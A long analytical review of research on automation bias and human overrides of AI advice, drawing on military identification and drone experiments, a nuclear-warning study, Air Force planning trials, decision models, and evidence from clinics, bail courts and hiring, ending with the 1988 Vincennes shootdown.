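Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tails. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft in each of ten rounds. In most rounds, an adviser then gave its own identification, and participants could keep their answer or switch. The researchers described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

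The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, whatever the description. The participants did hardly better than chance themselves, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice. They switched their answers after 23% of all advice. Random advice contradicts half of a person's answers, however accurate the person is, and people have little reason to switch when the adviser agrees. So participants probably switched in nearly half of the disagreements.

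Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, which combined a short quiz, familiarity with the subject and experience of programming and AI applications. The table shows how the predicted chance of switching after AI advice changed as each score rose:

| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
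| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a short introduction to AI could make some people more deferential to it. But the study did not test this, because it compared people with different levels of knowledge rather than teaching anyone about AI. The results for the most knowledgeable people also come from a very small group, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

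The curve describes reliance, not automation bias, because it also counts switches from wrong answers to right ones.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who had attended university and were no older than 25. They measured errors only in the five easier rounds, in which the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft.

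| | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

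The adjusted rates are about twice the raw ones because they exclude the trials in which the AI was right, roughly half of the total. Nobody could follow wrong advice in those trials, so including them makes people look more careful than they were. The adjustment also accounts for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

The 8.3% and 18.2% figures understate how often people gave up a right answer, because some participants had already chosen the wrong answer when the AI agreed with them. Assuming participants were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, wrong advice made the cadets abandon about 11% of their right answers and the public about 35%.

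The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less informative. If the AI was right in half of the cadets' 516 trials, 229 rejections would mean that they turned down 89% of its correct advice, which is hard to believe of people whose initial answers were mostly right. The count probably includes cadets who started with the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was about equally common in both groups and more common than automation bias, but the count supports neither conclusion if it includes such cases.

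The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is better supported, but its cause is unclear. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits training in its headline, but the paper says it cannot prove that training made the difference. West Point selects its students, and the cadets were much better at the task than the public. They were also mostly men, and they took the test three years after the public did, by which time chatbots had made AI's mistakes familiar to many people. The gap remained after the statistical adjustment, but background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, which gives little support to the idea that knowing more about AI protected the cadets. A fairer test of training would randomly assign half of a class to a course and test everyone afterwards.

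The cadets switched more often after advice from an adviser described as extensively tested (8.5%) than from one described as still in testing (4.6%), while the public's rates barely differed between the two (11.7% and 11.4%). Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if a force describes its testing honestly, but it did not help the cadets here because the advice was random.

Participants switched at similar rates after AI and human advice. The rates were 6.5% and 6.1%, respectively, for cadets, and 12.1% and 11.1% for the public. Much of what looks like automation bias in this task may therefore be a general willingness to accept advice.

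The test could not detect omission errors. Cadets who received no advice could not change their answers, so the results don't show whether cadets would notice an aircraft that the AI failed to flag.

### Advice from a robot that guessed

People deferred to AI advice far more often in a simulated drone mission by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. The researchers first showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and told them that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths. Participants then saw eight aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. They rated their confidence, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided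 whether to fire a missile.

The robot warned participants that it could be wrong but did not tell them it was guessing. It disagreed with half of each participant's answers, regardless of whether those answers were right. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been correct.

| | 135 students, in person | 423 US adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
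| Final identification correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Kept their identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

The fall in accuracy from 72.1% to 53.8% applies only to cases where the robot disagreed with the students. In the other half, the robot agreed and almost nobody changed their answer, so the students' overall accuracy probably fell by about 9 percentage points, which is still a large drop given that the robot's advice was worthless.

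The robot's appearance mattered little. Students deferred to a life-sized humanoid in the room about as often as to one projected on a screen. In the online experiment, the reversal rate was 67.9% with an animated humanoid and 65.1% with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box. Military software looks much more like the text box, so the use of humanoid robots in these experiments is not a good reason to dismiss the result.

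Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have inferred that something was wrong with the robot because it disagreed with them so often. But its disagreement in 6 of 12 cases was only weak evidence of a fault. A student who is right 72% of the time and a robot that is right 90% of the time would disagree in about 4 of 12 cases if their errors were independent.

Reversing was also reasonable given what participants believed. In the online experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Their mistake was rating the robot so highly when it had never shown any accuracy. A force could lead analysts into the same mistake by issuing them software without telling them how often it has been right.

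Participants were less willing to change their identification from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that people are less likely to follow wrong advice to attack than wrong advice to hold fire. Neither experiment included a human adviser, so they cannot show whether participants would have deferred less to a person who guessed.

### A false nuclear warning

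*AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes a nuclear-warning experiment by Tao in which participants could look at the evidence again, unlike those in the drone task. The 113 participants read about five crises between the United States and North Korea. For each, they had one minute and 45 seconds to study 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

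Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model. It was reliable in all four of these crises for one group, but raised one obvious false alarm for the other. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but the assessment gave a 67% chance of launch and recommended a strike.

| Group | Struck first in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
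| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable | 31.4% |
| AI that had raised a false alarm | 9.1% |

These percentages match 3 of 34, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44 participants, 113 in total. The effect is large, but it depends on about eight extra people choosing to strike. The AI used only the indicators the participants could see, so they were not deferring to secret intelligence. They may still have thought the AI could weigh 25 indicators better than they could in under two minutes.

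Participants tended to strike once they put the chance of a launch at about 61%, and the AI's estimate was slightly above that. An equally mistaken estimate of 50% might have alarmed people just as much but led to fewer strikes.

Tao concludes that seeing the AI fail protected people against automation bias. Seeing the failure made them less likely to strike on a doubtful warning, but the experiment did not test whether they would also have ignored a warning that the indicators supported. If they would have, they had learned from the early failure to distrust the system rather than to tell its good advice from its bad.

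Tao also ran two language models in the participants' place, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model struck in the fifth crisis. With advice that had been reliable, GPT-4 struck in 40% of runs and GPT-3.5 in 90%. Both models are long out of date, but their behaviour is a reason to test any model that a military wants to use to check another.

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025), another nuclear survey experiment, examines how the people being threatened see an adversary who has given up the power to override. In its scenario, Vladimir Putin either keeps the final decision on a nuclear launch or hands it to a computer. One hypothesis is that automation makes people expect an accident. The experiment does not test how well anyone uses the power to override.

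### What officers say they trust

Senior officers have taken part in surveys more often than in tests of this kind. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer rated their trust in nine imaginary AI military technologies, which varied in precision, human control, expected casualties and several other features.

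On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It averaged 0.68 when a human and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust fell to 0.47 at the highest number of civilian deaths and rose with international regulation. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it was.

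Lushenko argues that these answers contradict claims that military personnel defer to machines uncritically. The answers show that officers have discerning opinions about AI, but an officer with such opinions can still confirm a wrong label. Evidence on whether opinions predict behaviour is mixed. In the nine-country study, people who trusted AI more switched their answers more often after its advice. In the West Point comparison, opinions of AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice.

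### Air force trials

The US Air Force has tested AI planning software with serving personnel in DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of two-week trials near Las Vegas. The trials are closer to real command work than any of the experiments above. The software proposes plans, and the operators decide which to use.

The second trial, in summer 2025, tested software that matches weapons to targets. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while human crews took about 16 minutes to produce three. But Major General Robert Claude said that not all of the software's options were viable. For example, it could recommend a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy skies. A crew that checked that plan against the weather could easily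 have rejected it.

Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* reports that two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised that to over 90%. At 70%, 90 of 300 plans would be unusable. A person who spent one minute on each plan would need five hours to find them, so a crew could not check every plan. They would look at the few that the software ranked highest, so the ranking would matter more than the overall share of valid plans.

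The third trial involved American, Canadian and British operators. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account, Henley reports that 97% of the best software's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the plans people made. The gap between typical software and typical people is presumably smaller, since the 97% is for the best software only. The organisers had to add the weather by hand because the simulation did not fully include it, so the 97% doesn't show that the software had learned to avoid infrared weapons on cloudy days.

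Operators' trust grew during the trial. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who had been sceptical, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a starting point. Editing a plan is a common and useful kind of override, but participants in the experiments above could only accept or reject the AI's recommendations.

The accounts of these trials don't report how many plans the operators rejected or whether they were right to reject them. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, which describes a 2026 trial with a mixed Air Force and Space Force crew, doesn't report this either. Rising trust is good if the software deserves it, but nobody can tell whether it does without a record of the good and bad plans that operators accepted and rejected.

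The War Zone gives an anecdote about the opposite problem. In an earlier test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a fighter pilot was convinced that an AI assistant was dangerous and switched it off before it could help.

### Why the rates differ so much

The 3.9% for cadets and the 58.3% for students in the drone task look like evidence that cadets are 15 times as careful. But the 3.9% is a share of all trials with AI advice and includes only switches to wrong answers. The 58.3% is a share of disagreements and includes every switch. The comparison is fairer if the same measure is used for everyone:

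| Group | Switched, as a share of all advice |
|---|---|
| West Point cadets | 14% |
| Young public, aircraft task | 23% |
| Students, drone task | about 30% |
| US adults online, drone task | about 35% |

The first two figures come from Kahn and colleagues' summary tables and cover human as well as AI advice. Elsewhere, their paper gives overall rates half as high and does not explain the difference. The figures for the drone task are averages across cases where the robot agreed and cases where it disagreed. On this measure, the students switched about twice as often as the cadets, rather than 15 times as often.

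Some of the remaining gap probably depends on whether people could check the advice. The visible features were enough to identify the aircraft in the easier rounds, but in the drone task the symbol had disappeared and people had to rely on memory. In the nine-country study, people switched their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds, which is consistent with this explanation.

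People also keep answers they feel sure of. Students who resisted the robot had rated their confidence in their first answer at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who gave way. In the nine-country study, people who got every practice round right switched their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. The cadets' better practice scores may therefore have made them less likely to switch, although the gap between them and the public remained after adjustment for those scores.

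Feedback can make people more or less likely to follow an AI's advice. Participants in the drone task never learned whether the robot was right, so they still thought highly of it after 12 rounds in which it was only guessing. In the nuclear experiment, four good results made people more willing to strike on the AI's advice, and one false alarm removed the effect.

Motivation may also affect automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, experts did tasks from their own field, while several of the other nine used online workers with no stake in the result. The review suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the AI properly. Lack of incentive cannot be the whole explanation, because the radiologists in the mammogram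 study were also doing familiar work and still often followed wrong suggestions.

### Experienced crews in combat

None of these studies measured how often an experienced crew in combat accepts wrong advice or rejects right advice. The cadets had not yet commanded anyone, the war-college officers answered a questionnaire, and the air force crews worked in a simulation.

People might defer to AI advice more or less in combat than they did in these experiments. Tao notes that they may check more carefully when the stakes are real, but that stress, time pressure and months of good experience with a system could make them defer more. The aircraft and drone tasks provide little evidence about the effect of long experience, because about half of the advice was wrong. A crew with a reliable system may go weeks without seeing an error.

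Studies can run far longer than the West Point test, which typically took 12 minutes. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with an ethics adviser, either a humanoid robot or a person. However, moral advice is a different matter from identifying a target.

The experiments also pair one person with one adviser. They leave out the staff officer who has already endorsed the target, the commander who wants the list cleared and the friendly unit asking for help. Kahn and colleagues propose testing teams, as well as sergeants and mid-career officers.

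The DASH trials could supply some of the missing evidence with little extra work, since they already bring together serving operators, realistic problems and judgments about which plans are viable. The organisers could mix a few plausible but unusable plans with the good ones, without telling the crews which were which, and record what the crews did with each. They would also need to include good plans that look odd, because otherwise a crew could get a perfect score by rejecting anything unfamiliar.

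## Wrong and right overrides: what measured outcomes show

The Air Force trials did not show whether crews were right to reject the plans they did. Judging an override requires knowing the correct answer, which courts, employers and hospitals learn more often than armed forces do. A calculation with made-up numbers helps interpret the evidence from these settings by showing that an analyst can be right to veto a strike even when the AI is probably correct.

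### When a person and an AI disagree

Suppose an AI labels vehicles correctly 90% of the time and an analyst working alone does so 80% of the time. Targets and non-targets are equally common and equally easy to recognise, and the analyst's errors are independent of the AI's. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

- AI right, analyst wrong: 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases
- AI wrong, analyst right: 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of cases

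The analyst and the AI disagree in 26% of cases, and the analyst is right in 31% of those (8 ÷ 26). If the analyst's view always prevails, accuracy falls from 90% to 80%.

The answer changes if a wrong strike costs nine times as much as a miss, because a strike then needs 90% certainty under the cost-ratio rule. When the AI says "target" and the analyst says "not a target", the chance of a target is 18 ÷ 26 = 69%. The AI is probably right, but the analyst should still stop the strike. For 100 vehicles, 50 of them targets, with 1 penalty point for a miss and 9 for a wrong strike, the results are:

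| Rule | Correct strikes | Missed targets | Wrong strikes | Correct decisions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the AI | 45 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 50 |
| Follow the analyst | 40 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 100 |
| Strike only if both say "target" | 36 | 14 | 1 | 85% | 23 |
| Strike if either says "target" | 49 | 1 | 14 | 85% | 127 |

Giving the analyst a veto lowers accuracy by five points but more than halves the penalty, so a force that judged its analysts only by accuracy would abolish a useful safeguard. The base rate also matters. If only one vehicle in ten is a target, a vehicle that both the AI and the analyst identify as a target has just an 80% chance of being one, which is too low to justify a strike without more evidence.

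An analyst can also raise accuracy by overriding selectively. Suppose the same analyst is right 98% of the time on a recognisable fifth of the vehicles and about 75% of the time on the rest. Overriding the AI only on that fifth raises accuracy to 91.6%, with about two overrides per 100 vehicles instead of 26.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In the table, the AI and the analyst agree on "target" 37 times and are right 36 times, or 97%. That figure holds only if their errors are independent. If both judged the same blurred video, and the AI's output already reflected everything the analyst noticed, the analyst's agreement would add nothing and the chance that the call was right would still be 90%. Treating overlapping information as independent is called correlation neglect.

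*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) and *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) both model the effects of correlation neglect. They describe evidence as a pool of cues, some held only by the person, some only by the AI, and some by both. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. Someone who neglects correlation adds the AI's evidence to their own as if λ were zero.

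Kong and colleagues measure the strength of evidence by a quantity τ, such that anyone who relies on it is right with probability Φ(√(τ ÷ 2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Being right 80% of the time corresponds to a τ of 1.42, and 90% to 3.28. Let r be the AI's τ divided by the person's. If the person neglects correlation completely but otherwise gives the AI's evidence its full weight, the AI alone beats the assisted person when

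λ > (1 + r) ÷ (2r²)

For the AI and analyst above, r is 2.32 and the cut-off is about 0.31. With no overlap, the assisted analyst is right 93.7% of the time, more often than the AI alone, because the AI and the analyst now each contribute the strength of their evidence as well as a label. With an overlap of 0.43, the maximum possible here, the assisted analyst is right 88.7% of the time, less often than the AI alone. An analyst who allowed for the overlap would never do worse than the AI.

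A weak AI can make people less accurate than they would be without it if they already have more than half of its evidence. In this example, an AI that is right 70% of the time and shares nine tenths of its evidence with the analyst lowers the analyst's accuracy slightly, from 80% to about 79%.

Distrusting an AI can reduce accuracy as much as double counting can. Kong and colleagues fitted their model to 2,199 answers from an experiment in which online workers tried multiple-choice questions before and after seeing an AI's response. The workers gave the AI only about 0.285 of the weight it deserved. An analyst who gave the AI that little weight would be right 90.0% of the time even with no overlap, no better than the AI alone. Seeing the AI's response raised the workers' accuracy from 61% to 82%, but those using GPT-4o reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% that GPT-4o scored alone. Overlap was low,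 at 0.07 for GPT-4o, and the data ruled out complete correlation neglect. The experiment is therefore good evidence of undertrust but weak evidence that double counting does much harm.

Double counting is a more plausible danger in targeting, where people often look at the same pictures as the software. Suppose an AI, an analyst and a staff officer each judge a target from one video, and each is right 80% of the time. A commander who treats their judgments as independent will think their agreement means there is a 98% chance they are right, but if all three relied on the same details, the chance is still only 80%.

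Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI improves, AI alone will eventually outperform people using AI, unless people get better at using it. They recommend training AI to predict what people miss. In targeting, a force could also give the analyst evidence the AI lacks, such as radio reports.

### Expertise that changes no decision

An analyst can know something the AI doesn't and still not improve a decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that the value of asking a person equals the expected loss from sticking with the AI's choice after hearing the person's view. That value is zero if no answer the person might give would change the best action.

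In the vehicle example, a vehicle that the AI labels "not a target" still has a 10% chance of being one. If the analyst disagrees with the label, the chance rises to 31%, far below the 90% threshold for a strike. All of the analyst's value, 27 penalty points per 100 vehicles, therefore comes from checking the vehicles that the AI calls targets. Overriding the AI to start an attack would require much stronger evidence. For example, an analyst who was right 99% of the time about a particular vehicle could raise the chance that it is a target from 10% to 92%.

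Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, with five radiologists, five conditions and an AI. They took the tenth of cases in which each radiologist disagreed most with the AI and estimated how often the radiologist's opinion could not have improved the decision:

| Relative cost of errors | Certainty needed to act | Opinion had no decision value |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a condition is five times as bad as a false positive | 17% | 28.3% |
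| Equal | 50% | 11.2% |
| A false positive is five times as bad as missing a condition | 83% | 97.4% |

The radiologists knew the same things in all three rows. In the last row, the AI rarely gave a probability near the 83% threshold, so even sharp disagreement seldom moved a case across it. The figure would be lower for a targeting system that produced many scores just above its threshold. It is also based on estimated probabilities, with the majority vote of the other four radiologists used as the correct answer. But the result is a good reason to prioritize cases where an analyst's answer could change what happens over those with the biggest disagreements.

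### Why people reject good advice

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which gave the phenomenon its name, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants chose whether to tie their pay to the forecasts of an algorithm or a person. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person.

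*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reached the opposite conclusion, that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. Both findings can hold if people initially favour algorithms but turn against them after seeing errors. Tao's nuclear-warning experiment fits this explanation, since a single false alarm removed the AI's influence. The West Point test doesn't establish how common aversion is among soldiers.

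The cry-wolf effect has a different cause. When most alarms are false, people learn to dismiss alarms, including true ones. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital whose prescribing software raised an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of these clinically insignificant. A doctor who dismissed all 48 would have been right 44 times and missed four alerts that mattered. The hospital withdrew the system. A more selective version raised 75% fewer alerts, and staff accepted it more readily.

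Staff who receive more alerts tend to pay less attention. In a British study described in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode alerts more often, than those who received fewer than ten. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and cannot establish cause. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts, and some staff had switched alarms off.

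### Clinicians who dismiss alerts

Clinicians who override many alerts are not necessarily careless. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Reviewers judged from 29% to 100% of those overrides appropriate. For drug interaction warnings, the share ranged from 0% to 95%.

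The range is this wide partly because of how the studies defined "appropriate". Typically, pharmacists or doctors compared the clinician's stated reason with guidelines and the patient's chart. They agreed closely with one another, but they judged whether the reason was acceptable, not whether the patient was harmed. Only five of the 23 studies looked at harm, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more of it.

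Results also depend on which cases researchers check. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts in primary care, where clinicians accepted 40% of 24,849 alerts. The researchers checked eight overrides by each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and found 68% of them appropriate. They did not check the accepted alerts, so the study can't show how many clinicians followed bad advice.

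### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Bail decisions provide better evidence, because courts record whether released defendants return for trial or are arrested again. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large American city where judges see an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

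These overrides are hard to score for two reasons. A court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the outcomes cover only the people judges released. A judge may also overrule the algorithm out of leniency rather than disagreement about the risk, just as two commanders may agree on the odds of a wrong strike but differ on how bad it would be.

Angelova and colleagues dealt with the first problem by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, so the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges helps to estimate how those detained by strict judges would have behaved if released. They dealt with the second problem by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If both release 70% of defendants, any difference in misconduct reflects whom they released rather than how many.

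Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random. The better and worse judges overrode at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so their override rates did not show which judges were better.

The stronger and weaker judges differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had committed a violent offence while on release. In a survey, the stronger judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race.

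The method still depends on extrapolating from lenient judges and assuming that judges care only about misconduct. The researchers got similar results with other extrapolations and other definitions of misconduct. Earlier work is consistent with these results. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk.

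However, overrides can look bad or good depending on the algorithm. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) analysed early data from the first randomised trial of a bail algorithm, in which judges received a risk assessment in some cases but not others. *Man and machine* reports that judges followed the advice 70% of the time, but that it made no significant difference to their error rates. A later analysis of the trial found that the algorithm's recommendations contained more errors than the judges' unaided decisions, so following it more closely would have made their decisions worse.

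Fear of blame also affects how judges use advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow detention recommendations just before the vote, with little change in defendants' misconduct. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, perhaps because it made leniency less risky for the judge. Public scrutiny can evidently make people follow an algorithm more often without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

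Override rates can also differ by race. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites evidence from Kentucky that judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. A single override rate for all cases would hide this difference.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that gave applicants for low-skilled service jobs a computer-scored test, which marked the most promising applicants green. The data covered more than 300,000 hires, according to Carrier Management (2015). Managers who more often hired against the test's ratings made worse hires on average, measured by how long the hires stayed.

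Firms never learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so the researchers compared managers who faced similar pools of applicants. The result therefore describes managers' habits, and some individual exceptions may have been good. A manager might also accept a faster worker who will leave sooner. The pattern still resembles the one in the bail courts, where people had extra information and most used it badly.

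### People and AI compared across many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, or 0.64 standard deviations) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23). People had the final say in more than 95% of the systems.

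The result depended strongly on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). One set of experiments with the same design shows both patterns:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

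Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A bird expert can tell when the AI's suggested species is clearly wrong, but someone who can barely recognise a fake review has little basis for rejecting the AI's verdict on one.

Newer AI has not removed the gap. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost all of them new to the analysis. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

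These averages may understate how much people can learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found only ten in which participants received the right answers as they went along. Human–AI combinations scored 0.12 with such feedback and −0.17 without it, relative to the better of the human or the AI alone. Neither figure differs clearly from zero. When the AI also explained its advice, combinations scored 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

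### From courts and clinics to war

The civilian percentages don't transfer to war, because they depend on the skill of particular people and the quality of particular software. The finding that people who do the same job can differ greatly in how well they override, even if they override equally often, probably does transfer. A force therefore needs to check its own analysts' overrides against what was actually true, which is much harder in war than in civilian work.

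Courts have no outcome data for the defendants they detained. Armed forces mostly lack such data for the objects they spared, and may take months to learn what they struck. If an analyst wrongly stops a strike on a launcher, the mistake may become obvious when the launcher fires the next day, but nobody finds out when an analyst rightly stops a strike on a civilian truck. Analysts who learn from this one-sided feedback may come to veto too few strikes. Berger and colleagues note that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning.

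An adversary can also make the analyst more accurate than the AI. If new camouflage cuts the AI's accuracy in the vehicle example from 90% to 70% while the analyst stays at 80%, the analyst is right in 63% of disagreements instead of 31%, and following the analyst becomes the better policy. But an analyst who has learned to defer to the AI may not notice the change. A good decoy may instead fool both of them with the same picture, so their agreement is least reliable when the enemy is trying hardest to deceive them.

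The standard for a good override also changes when errors can kill people. Most of the civilian experiments scored accuracy or something similar, and by that measure the analyst's veto in the first table looks like a mistake. But a force that values civilian lives highly should accept many vetoes that turn out to be wrong.

A force could borrow the bail researchers' method by assigning cases to analysts at random and comparing the analysts' decisions with the software's at the same approval rate. It would need reliable findings about what its strikes hit, and many cases per analyst. It would also have to assume that the results of strikes approved by less cautious analysts show what the cautious ones turned down. That assumption is weak where analysts approve few strikes or the enemy changes tactics every month, and exercises with known answers would be a better test in those cases.

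## Air defence and missile warning: overrides in seconds or minutes

Official inquiries compared what crews did with what their equipment recorded after the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner in 1988 and Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft in 2003. In 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported a missile attack. No launch followed, and most of the evidence about the incident comes from the officer who dismissed the alarm. These cases can show how overrides work or fail, but not how often they do.

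### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later, the ship hit the airliner with two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

Writers cite the case as an example of two opposite errors. Kahn and colleagues think the crew missed a correct identification by the ship's Aegis system. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, attributes the shootdown mainly to automation bias. In her account, Aegis displayed the airliner with a fighter's icon, and the crew fired despite contrary evidence such as the plane's size.

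The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) supports parts of both accounts. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, had tapes of the ship's radar data and of many of the buttons its operators pressed. They make it possible to separate the data from what people made of it:

| | Content | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|
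| Data in the main computer | Aircraft climbing throughout; transponder sending only a Mode III code, which any aircraft can use | Yes |
| Separate transponder readout | A brief Mode II code, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters | Probably a real signal, but from another aircraft |
| Labels on the screens | "Unknown-assumed enemy", then "F-14" | No |
| Spoken reports | An F-14, later one that was losing altitude | No |

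As the airliner took off, the sailor supervising identification set the readout to query transponders (radios that answer identification queries) around the airport. Someone had to move the query zone for it to follow the aircraft, but he left it in place for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the readout could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He announced a possible F-14, and another crew member put that label on the large screen.

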